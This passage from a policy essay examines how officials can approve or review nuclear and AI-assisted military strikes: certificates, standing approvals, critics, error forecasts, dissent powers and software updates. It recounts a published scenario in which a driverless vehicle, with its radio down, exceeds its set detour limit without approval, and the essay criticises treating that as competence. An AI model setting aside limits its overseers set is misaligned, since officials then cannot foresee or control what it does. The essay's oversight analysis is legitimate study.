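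The defense secretary's certificate would prove where the order came from, roughly as a digital signature does. The attorney general's would be more useful, because nobody can judge the legality of a strike without knowing something about its target. But neither official would have to forecast what the strike would do. Blair considers the proposal one of the strongest of its kind, but thinks the legal certificate could become a rubber stamp unless officials work out firm guidelines beforehand.

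The strongest objection is that the procedure takes time. In their longer article, *The President and the Bomb* (2018), Betts and Waxman treat the delay as an advantage. They compare the existing consultation with advisers to a speed bump and say that the system needs a "circuit breaker". They concede that the added steps could matter if an enemy were about to launch and the president wanted to strike first. They answer that the president can wait because US forces can survive an enemy first strike, and that conventional weapons should do the job if a US first strike is necessary.

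*The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017) replies, as other critics do, that the present system has helped to prevent nuclear war for more than seventy years. That record is good evidence about deterrence, but we can learn little from it about what would happen if a president gave a reckless order, because no president is publicly known to have given one. Congress had not acted on the issue by early 2022, according to Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022).

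The certificates would do little about false alarms, because Betts and Waxman exempt orders given under enemy attack, and a false alarm looks like an enemy attack. The exemption would remove the second official in the situation Brzezinski faced. Similarly, an exemption for missile defence would not have protected the British Tornado.

The more direct solution is to remove the deadline. Shooting down a missile protects the people beneath it, but nuclear retaliation doesn't stop the incoming missiles. The hurry comes from wanting to use the land-based missiles and the command system before the attack destroys them. Blair would eliminate the silo missiles and rely on submarines, which can wait months for orders. A Carnegie Endowment (2019) paper proposes letting the president "decide under attack" by ordering a response that crews would carry out later. Its author argues that the present rush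 risks both responding to a false warning and failing to respond to a real attack.

Defenders of the current posture point out that the president does not have to launch on warning and that US forces can withstand a first strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*. These points make the option to launch on warning less dangerous, but also less necessary. Simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggest that hundreds of silo missiles would survive a first strike, according to the defence website War on the Rocks.

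The better argument for keeping the option to launch before enemy missiles land is that the attack might disable the command system. Analysts at IDA, a research institute that works for the US government, note that a president can always wait, but that waiting may leave the country worse off in that case. Blair partly agrees, since he makes protecting that system the first priority of nuclear modernization. If the president's successor could still reach the submarines after an attack, the president would have little reason to decide in six minutes. The United States can therefore largely choose whether it must answer before the missiles land, even though the opponent determines how long they take to arrive.

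### Moving the deliberation earlier

Where nobody can remove the deadline, officials can deliberate in advance and issue a standing approval. They spend days debating a rule about what machines may attack, where and when, and how much harm they may cause. The machines then act within that rule without further approval.

For the invented order against "class 7", a standing approval might allow attacks on mobile air-defence radars within a marked area between two and eight in the morning. It might limit the number of attacks to four, prohibit any within 300 metres of the clinic, and require one specified version of the software. An official who has studied those terms for two days can know far more about the attack than someone who receives four separate requests during the night.

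Reviewing a rule in advance also takes less labour than reviewing each strike. If 20 officials spend two eight-hour days on a rule that goes on to cover 5,000 strikes, they work 320 hours in total. Three ten-minute reviews of each strike would take 2,500 hours. But if the rule has a flaw that affects 2% of strikes, the machines will repeat it about 100 times before anybody notices.

Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders extensive authority in advance to use nuclear weapons. Blair writes that Washington rolled this back at the end of the Cold War because it could weaken civilian control. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* recommends a better kind of preparation. Every prepared option for using a nuclear weapon would receive a full policy and legal review and the defense secretary's approval, and reviewers would test it against a red team's version of the enemy's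 plans. The president would still decide, but from options that others had already challenged.

Early review can also become a formality. Blair reports that military lawyers have certified target plans with more than 1,500 aim points, many hundreds of them in cities. He doubts that anyone could reach that result by applying the law scrupulously. People who have plenty of time and no particular victim in mind may even find it easier to approve something terrible.

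The limits in a standing approval also differ in how well software can enforce them. A clock and a navigation system can reliably enforce limits on time and area. A limit on target type is only as reliable as the recognition software, whose mistakes were the reason for wanting a limit. A limit on civilian harm depends on an estimate that may omit passersby. Approvers who doubt the software should therefore approve a smaller area and a shorter period, because those limits still hold when the software mistakes a bus for a radar.

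Landmines show the danger of an approval with no end date. A mine is a kind of standing approval to attack whatever steps on it in one place, and old mines still kill farmers decades after the wars in which they were laid. A 1996 treaty protocol requires mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy or deactivate themselves within set periods. Any standing approval should likewise expire unless somebody renews it, rather than continue until somebody remembers to cancel it.

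### What the remedies gain and lose at this level

Even a three-day delay before a rule takes effect does little harm, since the rule isn't aimed at any one target. But the rule reflects only what officials knew when they signed it. If families fleeing another district move into the area it covers on its second night in force, the earlier delay doesn't protect them. A rule for a crowded city might therefore have to expire every 24 hours, and one for a stretch of open sea every month.

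The critic gets preparation time that a single strike rarely allows, and can also test the proposed rule. Staff could run the rule on last month's recorded drone video and list everything the machines would have attacked. The critic would then examine the strangest cases. If the rule would have hit three school buses, the officials would learn that from the recording.

Such a test works only while next month's conditions resemble last month's. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would not perform well on images of Russia or Germany. An enemy will also change its behaviour once it notices what the machines attack, perhaps by parking launchers beside schools or painting buses to look like launchers. The critic has to repeat the test on new recordings, and an old result should count for little after the front line moves.

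When a rule covers many strikes, the statement of effects should have to show approvers the expected number of wrong targets, because a small percentage for a single strike sounds reassuring. If each strike has a 2% chance of hitting the wrong target, a rule covering 400 strikes can be expected to hit about eight. The forecast is also easier to test over a large group of strikes.

An official could suspend the rule when errors far exceed the forecast. If the forecast error rate is 2% and the machines make 100 strikes, six or more wrong targets would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time, so six is a reasonable threshold. But if the true rate had risen to 6%, there would still be a 44% chance of fewer than six errors, and the rule would stay in force. By the time the official suspends the rule, the machines will have struck at least six wrong targets. This check also needs investigators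 who can identify a wrong target within hours, which few armed forces have attempted.

Dissent is easier against a rule than against a strike in progress. An engineer who knows how often the software confuses buses with armoured carriers can speak up during the days of debate over the rule, when a pause does the commander little harm. Once the rule is in force, an analyst on duty who recognizes a target as a clinic is in a worse position, because she is objecting to something senior officials have already approved and nobody will ask for her signature.

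She therefore needs a power that lasts as long as the rule. She should be able to remove a single target immediately and suspend the whole rule for an hour while an official reviews her evidence. Otherwise a standing approval could silence the people who first see that conditions have changed.

### "Meaningful human command"

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent proposal for delegating within limits. Hepworth and colleagues want meaningful human command to replace "meaningful human control", the common demand that a person supervise a weapon and be able to intervene. They think constant supervision is too slow and fails when an enemy jams the link.

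Their model is mission command, a tradition that began in the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose the method. In their version the subordinate may be a machine acting within limits that experts have tested and certified. The philosopher Kate Devitt had used the same phrase in 2023 for "advance control directives", modelled on the medical documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could not speak. This comparison fails at the same point as the analogy with medical consent, because a commander's directive puts other people at risk.

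Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional rescue. A driverless vehicle must carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes. The commander chooses a partly hidden one and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a detour would add more than 5% to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander with a recommendation. Dust slows it, adding 2–3%, and it handles this without notifying the commander. Then a fallen tree requires a detour of 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of it partway and approves.

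The first half of the story is a good example of informed approval. The commander compares three options, sees the risks of each and sets a clear point at which the vehicle must request approval. The second half is weaker, because that limit stopped working when the radio failed. The paper treats the unapproved detour as proof of the machine's competence.

In a rescue, setting aside a limit to continue the mission may be right, since stopping would probably kill the soldier. In an attack, the safe response is usually to stop. A drone that loses contact and finds its target 7% outside the permitted area should hold fire, however well an attack would serve the commander's purpose. If software can set aside a limit for the sake of the larger mission, the official who approved the limit can't foresee what the weapon will do.

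Hepworth and colleagues also write that nobody measures a machine's "understanding" of an order, or has even defined it. They aim to shape a machine's choices rather than predict them, because prediction may not always be possible. Informed approval requires foresight, yet an official could carefully approve the purpose and limits and still have little idea which actions the machine would choose. Such delegation is safest when every action within the limits would be acceptable. Supply runs and rescues may often meet that test, but attacks in a city rarely will.

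### Which remedies each type of order can bear

The table sorts orders by how long the decision can wait. The times are rough.

| Type of order | Time available | Delay | Critic | Statement of effects | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception of incoming fire | Seconds | Only before activation | Tests the identification rules beforehand | One forecast for the whole watch | Operator can hold fire, at some risk |
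| Time-sensitive strike | Minutes to hours | As long as one named check | One person with the raw video | A few lines on the worst plausible effect | Any objection pauses it for minutes |
| Planned strike | Hours to days | Full, alongside other planning | Written case and written answer | One scored page | One objection, then a second vote |
| Campaign | Days to weeks | Full, with renewal dates | Red team with a rival plan | Cumulative harm to homes, water and hospitals | Open to staff at every level |
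| Loosening the machines' limits | Days | Longest | Replays past data under the new limits | What the machines would newly attack | One objection, then a second vote |

None of the remedies can be used at the moment an interceptor is fired. They have to be applied to the earlier decision to switch on the automatic mode, so the statement of effects should list the friendly or civilian aircraft that might resemble a missile and explain how to tell them apart. A critic who had asked about this at the Patriot batteries in 2003 might have found the missing identification code before the Tornado took off.

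Time-sensitive strikes are the hardest to classify, because commanders might give planned strikes that label to avoid the longer procedure. One test would exclude any building from the category unless the reason for attacking it was a person or weapon that had recently arrived and was likely to leave. In Kabul the final decision was urgent, but analysts had followed the white Corolla for eight hours, long enough for a critic to ask where the driver worked. The review should begin when staff start to follow a target, not when they ask for permission to fire.

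All four remedies can work for planned strikes, because the existing schedule already has time for them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a 72-hour cycle in which US staff choose targets, match them to weapons and coordinate aircraft and crews. A critic could work during those three days without delaying any flights. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope AI will greatly shorten the cycle. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, but that humans will always make the final decisions about what to shoot. If AI cut a day of paperwork, commanders could give some of that time to reviewers before deciding and still finish sooner.

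Campaign decisions are slow enough for every remedy, and they include setting the rules that bind thousands of later strikes. The statement of effects for a campaign should forecast the total damage, because the file on any single strike won't show that a district is losing its last water pump.

Loosening the limits on the machines needs the strictest treatment because it changes what every later approval permits. This includes raising the number of civilians a strike may endanger, lowering the confidence level the software must reach, enlarging the area where the machines may strike, and adding a type of target.

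Software updates belong in the same category, although officials may not see them as orders. Under the January strategy, the Pentagon wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of release. If an update changes which vehicles the software recognizes as "class 7", a standing approval signed in March can authorize different attacks in April without any change to its text. The directive on autonomous weapons would not force a new review if the software only recommends targets. A force could close this gap by making each standing approval lapse when the software version changes. Before anyone signed a new approval, the force could replay last month's recordings through the new model to see which vehicles it would attack that the old one would not.
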